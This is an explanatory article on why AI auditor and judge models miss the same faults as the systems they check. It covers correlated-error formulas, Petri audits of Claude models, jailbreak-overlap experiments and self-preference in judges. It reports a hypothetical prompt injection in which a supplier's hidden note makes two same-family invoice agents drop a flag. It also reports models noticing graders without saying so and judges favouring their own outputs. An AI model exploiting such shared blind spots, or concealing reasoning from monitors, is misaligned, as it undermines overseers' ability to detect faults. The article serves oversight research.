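# Shared blind spots when AI systems audit other AI systems, and how to reduce them

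## AI auditors and the faults they miss together

An auditor model is an AI model that people use to look for faults in another AI system, called the audited system, or in that system's output. Developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, use auditor models because a new model produces far more material than people can read. However, the auditor and the audited system may come from the same developer and have much of their training in common, so they may miss the same faults. A shared blind spot is a class of faults that both miss more often than would be expected by chance.

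*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), a preprint on the independence of AI audits, describes a hypothetical company whose AI agent compares invoices with purchase orders and flags any that do not match. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, which causes the agent to drop a flag. The company's internal auditors then have a second agent repeat the comparison. Both agents use models from the same family, meaning that the models come from one developer and share a base or training recipe. The second agent reads the same note, and the trick that worked on the first will tend to work on it too. The company ends up with two agents that agree on a wrong result. Ghanem and Al-Bander ran no experiment, but every part of the case is ordinary practice or a known attack.

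### What an auditor model does

Some auditor models look for flaws in code. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Both percentages measure recall, the share of real faults that an auditor finds. Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of faults, which is unknown in an ordinary audit. Anthropic also used its models to check its internal infrastructure, where they found more than 18,000 security flaws, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Recall can't be calculated from that count without knowing how many flaws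 the models missed.

An auditor could reach perfect recall by reporting everything as faulty, so recall means little without the false-flag rate, the share of sound items that an auditor reports as faulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to state both or neither. Even a small false-flag rate matters when faults are rare. If an auditor with 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate reads 1,000 faulty pieces of code and 100,000 sound ones, it produces 900 correct reports and 1,000 false ones, which someone then has to tell apart.

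Other auditor models read transcripts, the records of what an AI system wrote and did. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, notes that AI systems increasingly monitor the chain of thought of other AI systems, the step-by-step reasoning text a model produces as it works.

An auditor model can also question the audited system directly. The best-documented tool for this is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that a researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a few plain-language sentences that describe a situation to test. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations, while supplying files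 that reveal that an update tomorrow will make the adviser favour high-risk investments for every client. The auditor model writes the background instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also roll the conversation back to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the finished transcript on 36 dimensions by default, such as deception of the user or self-preservation. Researchers use these scores to filter the transcripts and read the most interesting ones, so they are unlikely to see a transcript that the judge scores as harmless.

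Judges make errors in both directions. Anthropic found that judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned even though the scoring rules explicitly excluded this. Judges also invented details of transcripts, but did so much less often once Anthropic had them extract quotations before writing their assessments.

### Claude models auditing a Claude model

Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its most detailed account of which models audited which is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The audit consisted of about 3,200 sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards and a Mythos model did the questioning, and Claude Mythos 5 was the judge.

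Claude models did much of the other reading too. Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and Anthropic's staff reviewed the summaries and underlying transcripts. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, while a person examined the claims that seemed noteworthy. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many of the company's internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything important. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

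All of these auditors came from the developer of the audited system. Anthropic names them openly and points out that Mythos 5 was not the model under evaluation. It lists three considerations about the audit's reliability: whether the behaviour is representative, how well the judge can reason about it, and whether the model was trying to please a grader. It does not list the common origin of the judge and the audited model. Anthropic also advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models with one another. This is sensible for most purposes, but it does not protect against a kind of fault that the judge never recognises, because such a fault adds nothing to any model's score and so does not affect the comparison.

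In addition to the audits by Claude models, experts at Anthropic read hundreds of transcripts themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests on a pre-release version. Mythos 5, one of the related auditors, objected that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic judged the review broadly reasonable and revised the text. But Mythos 5 was comparing the draft with internal records, so it could not have found a fault that left no trace in them.

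Anthropic's first published Petri study used five models from three developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) as both auditors and judges, and averaged the scores over all 25 pairings to limit the effect of any one model's bias. When it compared the judges, Anthropic found slight evidence that some favoured their own model family. Favouritism differs from a shared blind spot because a judge that scores a behaviour too leniently has still detected it. Averaging over judges from several developers helps with both problems, provided the judges do not all overlook the same thing.

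Anthropic has since passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with over 170 seed instructions. An independent owner makes the tool more credible, but whoever runs an audit still chooses the auditor and judge models, and can choose models related to the audited system.

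### Random and systematic misses

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so an auditor may overlook a fault on one reading and report it on the next. Because such misses are random, the auditor can catch more faults by reading again. If it misses a fault one time in ten purely by chance, it will miss that fault twice in a row only one time in a hundred.

A systematic miss recurs each time the same model repeats an audit, because its cause doesn't change. The cause may lie in the model's training, its instructions or what it can see. For example, when the audited model refused a request, early versions of Petri's auditor kept asking in similar ways or pressed harder, and usually got another refusal. They seldom rolled the conversation back to try something else. Running more sessions with the same auditor would mostly have produced more refusals. Anthropic addressed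 this by rewriting the auditor's instructions.

In the Opus 5 audit, each scenario ran about twice, with two different models asking the questions, so a behaviour that did not appear the first time could still appear in another run. The scoring had less protection, because Mythos 5 was the judge throughout. Anthropic acknowledges that a judge working from text would miss anything Opus 5 may have taken into account without writing it down, and rereading the text would not help. Anthropic looked for these omissions separately with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal computations, and found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader without mentioning it.

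How much a second reading helps depends on the mix of random and systematic misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with a model from reliability engineering, in which a share of misses is common-mode, meaning that both checkers fail for the same reason, and the rest occur independently. They assume, without measurements, that the common-mode share is 90% when the auditor and the audited system belong to the same family. On that assumption, a model with a 10% miss rate that looks for 1,000 faults misses 100, of which 90 are common-mode. A second reading by a model of the same family finds nearly all of the 10 random misses but none of the 90 common ones, and further readings by models of that family leave the same 90. With a common-mode share of 10%, the second reading would reduce the 100 misses to about 18.

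### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of faults that two checkers both miss. It depends on how often each of them misses and on their error correlation, which describes how strongly one checker's misses go with the other's, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the miss rates are *a* and *b* and the error correlation is *r*, then

joint miss rate = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

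The first term is the share of faults both checkers would miss if their misses were independent. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would then both miss 1%. The second term is the covariance of their misses. If each fault scores 1 when a checker misses it and 0 when it doesn't, the scores have a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)) for the first checker and √(*b*(1 − *b*)) for the second, and the covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. When the miss rates are equal, the formula simplifies to *a*² + *r* × *a*(1 − *a*), which rises linearly from *a*² to *a* as the correlation *r* goes from 0 to 1.

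For 1,000 faults and a miss rate of 10% each, the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation | Joint miss rate | Faults that escape both | Share of the first checker's 100 misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about 50 | about 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | none |

The last column is the relevant one when the audited system is itself the first checker. An agent that notices a fault in its own work can correct it, so the faults that reach the auditor are those the agent missed. An auditor with 90% recall over all faults may catch only half of these, and a general test of recall would not show this.

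Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the middle value, an average correlation of about 0.44, from other researchers' finding that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges. They call the figure indicative for audits, because those judges were scoring generated text, not looking for faults. It is used here as a plausible value even for models that are not closely related.

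Two models' separate recall figures are not enough to calculate how often both miss the same fault. In the vulnerability test, the Claude model Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 of the 1,829 vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, another Claude model, missed about 342. If their misses were unrelated, about 36 vulnerabilities would have escaped both. If Opus 5.5 missed everything that Mythos 5.2 missed, about 190 would have escaped both, and using Opus 5.5 as a second check would have caught nothing more. The correlation between their misses would then be about 0.71, the highest possible given their unequal miss rates.

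Weak evidence suggests that faults missed by several models together are not rare. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. The claim is second-hand and comes from the company that sells the model. The figure also excludes any bugs that Mythos 5.2 and the other models all missed, so it doesn't show how many there were.

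### What a second clean report adds

Suppose a system has a one in ten chance of having a certain serious fault, and two auditors each miss the fault 10% of the time when it is present and never raise a false alarm. One clean report lowers the chance of the fault to about 1 in 90. A second clean report lowers it to about 1 in 900 if the auditors' errors are independent, but only to about 1 in 180 if their errors have a correlation of 0.44. If the auditors always miss the same faults, the chance stays at 1 in 90. A reader who assumed independence would think the second report had cut the remaining risk tenfold, even if it had only halved it or left it unchanged. Two auditors with an error correlation of 0.44 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, a figure called their effective number.

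The correlation between auditors' errors can also differ by type of fault. Two auditors may err almost independently when checking for arithmetic slips but make nearly the same errors when checking for hidden instructions. A single average would hide that the second auditor helps least with hidden instructions.

Shared blind spots affect decisions about release because, as Taylor and colleagues observe, the case for a model's safety increasingly rests on audits and monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute, summarizing their work in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the properties that oversight depends on are not routinely tracked. Correlated errors are also easy to overlook because when two auditors miss the same fault, their agreement looks like confirmation, whereas if only one had missed it, the disagreement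 would have given people a reason to investigate.

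## What an auditor and the audited system share, and how it causes common misses

The first step in planning an audit is to list what the auditor model and the audited system have in common, because anything they share could make both miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the model's family and version, tuning data, tools, safety filters and hosting environment. Two systems can share some of these and not others, as when agents from two vendors run on different models but fetch their data with the same software. The table splits training into its stages and adds the instructions and the specification that both systems work from.

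| Shared component | How it could cause a common miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, the large collection from which a model first learns | The text repeats an error or rarely describes a certain kind of fault | Small effect in one controlled experiment |
| Base model, the result of pretraining | Both systems inherit the same weaknesses | Large effect in the same experiment, on small models |
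| Training on another model's outputs | A model picks up its teacher's errors | Shown for writing style and some traits, only proposed for misses |
| Preference data and safety tuning, which teach a model what kinds of answers to give | Both systems learn to accept the same kind of wrong answer | Proposed |
| Architecture (the layout of the network) and tokenizer (which splits text into units) | Both models process the text in a form that hides the fault | Proposed |
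| Prompts | The same instruction leads both systems to ignore something important | Proposed, with related evidence from false reports |
| Tools | Both systems read the same incomplete file | Documented cases of incomplete reading |
| Written specification | Both systems misread the same ambiguous requirement | Suggested by one security audit |

Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a formula for combining the components. Suppose that each shared component makes both systems miss a fault with some probability *g*, and that the components act independently. The probability that at least one of them causes a common miss is then

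1 − (1 − *g*₁) × (1 − *g*₂) × (1 − *g*₃) × …

In an example with invented numbers, a shared base model causes common misses for 5% of faults, shared tools for 3% and shared instructions for 2%. Together they cause common misses for about 9.7% of faults. Switching to an auditor with a different base model lowers this to 4.9%, and removing the rest requires different tools and instructions too. Ghanem and Al-Bander do not measure any of these probabilities, but some experiments show which components are likely to matter most.

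### The base model and its training text

In the preprint *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with the same training fail on the same inputs. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. They started with three base models for each of 25 collections of pretraining text. The three differed only in their random seed, a number that sets a model's initial values and the order in which it reads the text. The researchers then safety-tuned every base model twice, using the same examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

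All 150 models had the same architecture and about one billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model classified each answer as a refusal or not. Chang and colleagues calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the randomness of the answers. They also checked how often a prompt that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time had the same result with the other model.

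| What the two models had in common | Correlation of failure rates | Prompts that reliably broke both, as a share of those that reliably broke one |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining text, but separate base models | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models built on the same base failed on almost the same prompts. The correlation between their failures was 0.173 lower when the models had separate bases pretrained on the same text, and only another 0.032 lower when the text also differed. The order was the same for all 25 collections. Sharing a base therefore mattered about five times as much as sharing pretraining text.

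The common failures came from going through the same training run, not from the seed alone. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. Models from these three runs correlated at only 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for models with separate base models than to the figure for models that share one. Sharing only the initial values, or only the order of the text, made no detectable difference.

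The pretraining text mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. It explained 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, while the base model explained 32%, and the order of the safety tuning 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the pretraining text runs from 12% to 70%.

The term "family" covers both models that descend from one base and models that a developer pretrained separately with the same recipe. In this experiment, models with a common base shared nearly all their failures, but models pretrained separately on the same text shared hardly more than models pretrained on different text. Knowing that the auditor and the audited system come from the same family, or the same developer, is therefore not enough to predict how much their failures overlap.

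Even so, models with different bases and different text correlated at 0.779. Much of this agreement comes from the prompts, since every model tends to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects from a subset of 1,212 prompts, the extra correlation between models with a common base grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The models' identical architecture and safety tuning may also have contributed to the agreement. Less similar models can share failures too. Chang and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues (2025), who found that jailbreaks ranked similarly in difficulty across distinct models, though less so for one with added defences.

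The experiment is limited evidence about audits. The models are tiny by current standards, and failing to refuse a request is different from failing to notice a fault. The models with a common base also differed only in the order of their tuning examples. An auditor and an audited system that share a base would usually differ more, so their failures would probably correlate at less than 0.984. The classifier overlooked many refusals, but models with a common base still agreed more when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand without knowing which model had written them.

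### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, which can make two models alike even if they have different base models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text. After they tuned the base models of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT, the classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

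Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, tuning one base model, Alibaba's Qwen, on text by Llama and separately on text by Gemma. The classifier told the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the tuning data influenced style more than the base model did. This is compatible with the jailbreak results, which concern failures and pretraining text rather than style and tuning data. Sun and colleagues did not test whether models with a similar style also miss the same faults.

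Traits can also pass between models through data unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher model that favoured owls generated sequences of numbers. After the researchers fine-tuned a student model on these numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

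The proposed explanation is that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's parameters. If the student has the same base model, learning to produce those numbers moves its parameters towards the teacher's, so it acquires the trait too. Training a student with a different base model on the same numbers does not have this effect.

A blind spot might spread in this way if either the auditor or the audited system learned from the other's outputs, and reading the training data would not reveal it. This is speculative, because the experiments concerned preferences and harmful behaviour, not the ability to find faults. But it adds to the case for using different base models when one system has learned from the other.

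### Preference data, architecture and tokenizer

Preference data consists of answers that people or other models have compared or ranked. If the raters often preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model trained on their choices may give confident wrong answers, and an auditor trained on the same choices may approve of them. This is plausible, but the experiment by Chang and colleagues does not settle it. When they replaced the safety data for three of their base models, the advantage of a common base barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175), so that advantage does not depend on one particular set of safety data. Measuring the effect of shared safety data would require comparing models that share it with models that do not.

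The effect of architecture is hard to measure because developers usually change it together with the training data. Chang and colleagues varied the data and kept the architecture fixed, so they could not measure the architecture's effect. A direct test would train different architectures on the same text. Regressions across many existing models are a less direct way to separate the effects of architecture and data. Models from different developers may also be more alike than they seem. Sun and colleagues note that most use the Transformer architecture and learn from overlapping sources, such as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl.

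If an auditor and the audited system shared a tokenizer that turned two different characters into the same token, neither model could distinguish them, however much it was later trained. An auditor with a different tokenizer could, but how often such faults occur in practice is unknown.

### Prompts, tools and the written specification

Two models that use the same tool can miss the same fault, even if their training has nothing in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe measurements by a company that automatically checks a register of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, the tool had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. An auditor relying on this tool would miss any fault beyond that point, whichever model it used.

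Sharing a method of checking can also cause common misses. The company found 298 pages whose content had changed, but 294 of them were still the same length. Two auditors that compared only lengths would both have missed all but four of the changed pages.

A specification can mislead people or models that never communicate. In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai (2026) audited programs that separate teams had written to the same specification for the Ethereum blockchain. A common way to find bugs in such programs is to give them all the same input and compare the outputs, but this finds nothing if every team misread a requirement in the same way. Kamba and Sannai instead had an AI system turn the specification into a checklist. When one program failed an item, they checked the others for the same flaw.

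In a contest that covered 11 programs, 13 of the audit system's 17 valid findings came from follow-up checks. This suggests that the teams often made similar mistakes, although it does not show how many were due to ambiguous wording. If the model that writes a checklist misreads a requirement in the specification, every check based on that requirement repeats the error. Of the seven more serious faults that the first version of the system missed, four involved details of the specification or assumptions that the specification left unstated.

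Kamba and Sannai also found that 21 of their 37 rejected reports relied on wrong assumptions about whom the system trusted or what the contest covered. These reports described faults that weren't real, but a wrong assumption in a prompt, such as that a certain input is always trustworthy, could also lead both the auditor and the audited system to ignore a real fault.

### Self-preference and familiarity

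Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other sources. In an audit, a judge that favours its own outputs, or similar ones, may miss their faults.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng investigated whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, and tried to identify either the better summary or its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, but Panickssery and colleagues cautioned that this correlation did not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

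Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed familiarity as the cause instead. They suggested that judges favour text they find easy to predict (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. This would be a problem for audits because an auditor is likely to find a related model's text familiar too. However, familiarity seems to explain only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers in different languages, reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. Perplexity would then account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

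*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also found that self-preference had more to do with self-recognition and output length than with perplexity. In its main experiment, which comes close to measuring an auditor's misses, twelve models wrote programs and judged whether each program would pass a series of tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the true results. For the tests that a program failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

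GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Qwen3 235B showed no self-preference. GPT-5 still judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so a model can have a high ratio and make few errors. On a second set of tasks, which checked whether models had followed simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

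To check whether GPT-5's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed well above 1 in every group but the easiest. However, an average over twelve judges does not show which problems are hard for GPT-5 in particular. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it may write a faulty program and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding.

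*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that accounts for this. For questions on which a judge had given a worse answer than another model, the researchers measured how often the judge preferred its own bad answer to the better one, and how often it preferred a third model's bad answer to the same better one. A judge biased towards itself should choose its own bad answer more often than the third model's.

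Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The rest came from judges being unsure about questions they could not answer well themselves. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the 2024 summarisation experiment, GPT-4 no longer showed any self-preference. Some models still did in other tasks. On mathematics problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B supported its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues used mostly older models, so GPT-5's high ratio has not been tested this way.

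An auditor's lack of ability may be a more serious problem than bias towards its own work. An auditor that cannot solve a problem tends to miss errors in anyone's solution to it, and hiding the author's identity does not help. The audited system is likely to make errors on the problems it cannot solve, so an auditor with the same weaknesses will be least reliable where errors are most common.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a prewritten list of 200. The models then scored all the selections without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But this apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections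 and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models' selections were therefore distinctive, yet the judges did not favour their own selections. This counts against the idea that judges prefer what they would have chosen themselves. It does not rule out a preference for familiar wording, because every model chose from the same sentences.

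In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores when told that the selection was their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Panickssery and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that swapping the labels on summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one of two datasets. An auditor should therefore not be told who produced the work, which is easy to arrange.

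### Faults that are hard for every auditor

Two checkers can miss the same faults without sharing any components. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written independently to one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

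In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, separate programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Kamba and Sannai instead trace the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment to ambiguities in the specification. The difference matters in practice because a clearer specification would prevent misreadings but would not make a hard problem easier.

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation can be applied to auditors. Let *d* be the probability that a randomly chosen auditor misses a particular fault. If two auditors have nothing in common, they both miss that fault with probability *d*². The joint miss rate is the average of *d*² over all faults, which equals

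(average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The first term is how often joint misses would occur if misses were independent. The second is zero only if all faults are equally hard to find, so any difference in difficulty makes joint misses more common.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faults are hard and auditors miss 70% of them, while the other 900 are easy and auditors miss one in 30. Each auditor misses 70 hard faults and 30 easy ones, or 10% overall. Two unrelated auditors would both miss 49 hard faults and one easy one, or 50 in total, compared with 10 if every fault were equally hard. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, as high as the value that Ghanem and Al-Bander derived from a panel of AI judges. A correlation of this size is therefore not evidence of a common origin.

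Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their formula does not account for how hard a fault is to detect. It predicts no correlation between the misses of auditors that share no components, but these auditors would still miss the same hard faults. Replacing shared components can therefore reduce common misses only up to a point.

Difficulty also depends on the auditor. If two auditors find different faults hard to detect, the second term becomes the covariance between their values of *d*, which can be zero or negative. A second auditor that works differently can therefore be useful even if it misses as many faults overall as the first, provided it finds the ones that are hard for the first.

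### When the developer does not disclose lineage

People who set up an audit may not know a model's lineage, meaning its base model, training data, later tuning and any models it learned from. The model's outputs can give some clues. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on texts from five models, then tested it on texts from a sixth. It attributed 82.8% of the texts by xAI's Grok-2 to ChatGPT, and 76.0% of those by DeepSeek-V3 to Microsoft's Phi-4.

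This method can suggest a connection but not prove one. The classifier had to choose one of the five models, so it would have matched even an unrelated model to one of them. Differences in style do not rule out a connection either. Sun and colleagues could distinguish the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, even though the second was made directly from the first.

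A model's failures may be better evidence of its origin than its style is. Chang and colleagues compared the pattern of jailbreaks that worked on a model with the patterns of 75 candidates, one from each pretraining run. The closest match came from the correct run in all 75 cases, and it was still correct 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the pretraining text was harder. They succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, while guessing would succeed once in 25.

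This test needs a model from the same run for comparison. Chang and colleagues tried it only on models with the same safety tuning, so it may fail on a commercial model whose developer has tuned it differently. Comparing failures is useful even if it does not reveal a model's origin, because an auditor's user needs to know how much the failures overlap. If no such comparison has been made, Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown is not independent" applies, and an auditor with undisclosed lineage should get no credit for being different from the system it checks.

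## Measuring how often two models make the same mistake

An auditor that shares a developer or base model with the system it audits may repeat that system's mistakes, but only comparing their errors shows how often this happens. A tester has both models separately answer the same questions, for which the correct answers are known, and counts how often neither, one or both are wrong. Most published comparisons use multiple-choice questions, because an answer key makes errors easy to count and public leaderboards already contain answers from hundreds of models.

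### Two measures that allow for accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It is a poor measure of shared mistakes because it also counts the questions both models get right, so more accurate models can look more alike even when their errors are independent. On four-option questions, for example, two models with independent errors agree about 90% of the time if each is 95% accurate, but only about 33% of the time if each is 50% accurate.

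One solution is to consider only the questions that both models got wrong:

agreement when both are wrong = questions to which both give the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both get wrong

If the models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, this would be one third.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

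CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the models' accuracies and *k* is the number of options. The first term of the expected agreement is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. A positive value means they agree more often.

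For example, suppose an auditor and an audited system each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with these results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only the auditor wrong | 10 |
| Only the audited system wrong | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 |

The two models give the same answer 76% of the time. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer in 6 out of 10 cases, or 60%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

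A real comparison would need more questions. With only ten joint errors, the 95% interval for the 60% figure runs from about 31% to 83%, which includes the one third expected by chance.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it doesn't treat two models as opposites when one gives an option 51% and the other 49%. When these probabilities are unavailable, the calculation above works with the chosen answers alone. Results from the two versions are not interchangeable, because in the full version even two identical models score below 1 unless they are certain of every answer.

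Neither measure is ideal for an audit. Agreement when both are wrong does not depend on how many questions both models get wrong. It would still be 60% if the models in the example had both been wrong on only 5 questions and given the same answer to 3 of them. It is also useless for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether code contains a fault, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. CAPA still works for these decisions, but it combines missed faults with false alarms.

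*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, a 2026 study of approval decisions, recommends using agreement measures only as a preliminary screen. It estimates error correlations separately for each true state, because the same level of agreement can hide very different correlations. For an audit, this means measuring how often both models miss the same faulty item, and treating false alarms on sound items separately.

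### Common errors on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. A Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

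Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributed to this agreement, with the others held constant.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Difference in size greater by one standard deviation | −2.2 points | Not measured |
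| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy had about six times as large an effect as a shared developer on how often two models chose the same wrong answer. By these estimates, two accurate models from different developers would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for two average models from the same developer. Larger models also chose the same wrong answer more often, but size had almost no effect once the regression included accuracy. The small standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

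The third dataset came from a task closer to auditing. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and rated some of the matches themselves. The models' differences from these human ratings correlated at about 0.65 for an average pair of models from different developers. Having the same developer added 0.02 to the correlation, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

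Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 made unusually similar mistakes on HELM. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

To see how shared errors affect evaluation, the researchers used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because they had correctly answered some questions that the judge got wrong.

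### Similarity to the judge

Goel and colleagues tested whether real judgments show the same pattern. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA and to measure each model's actual accuracy.

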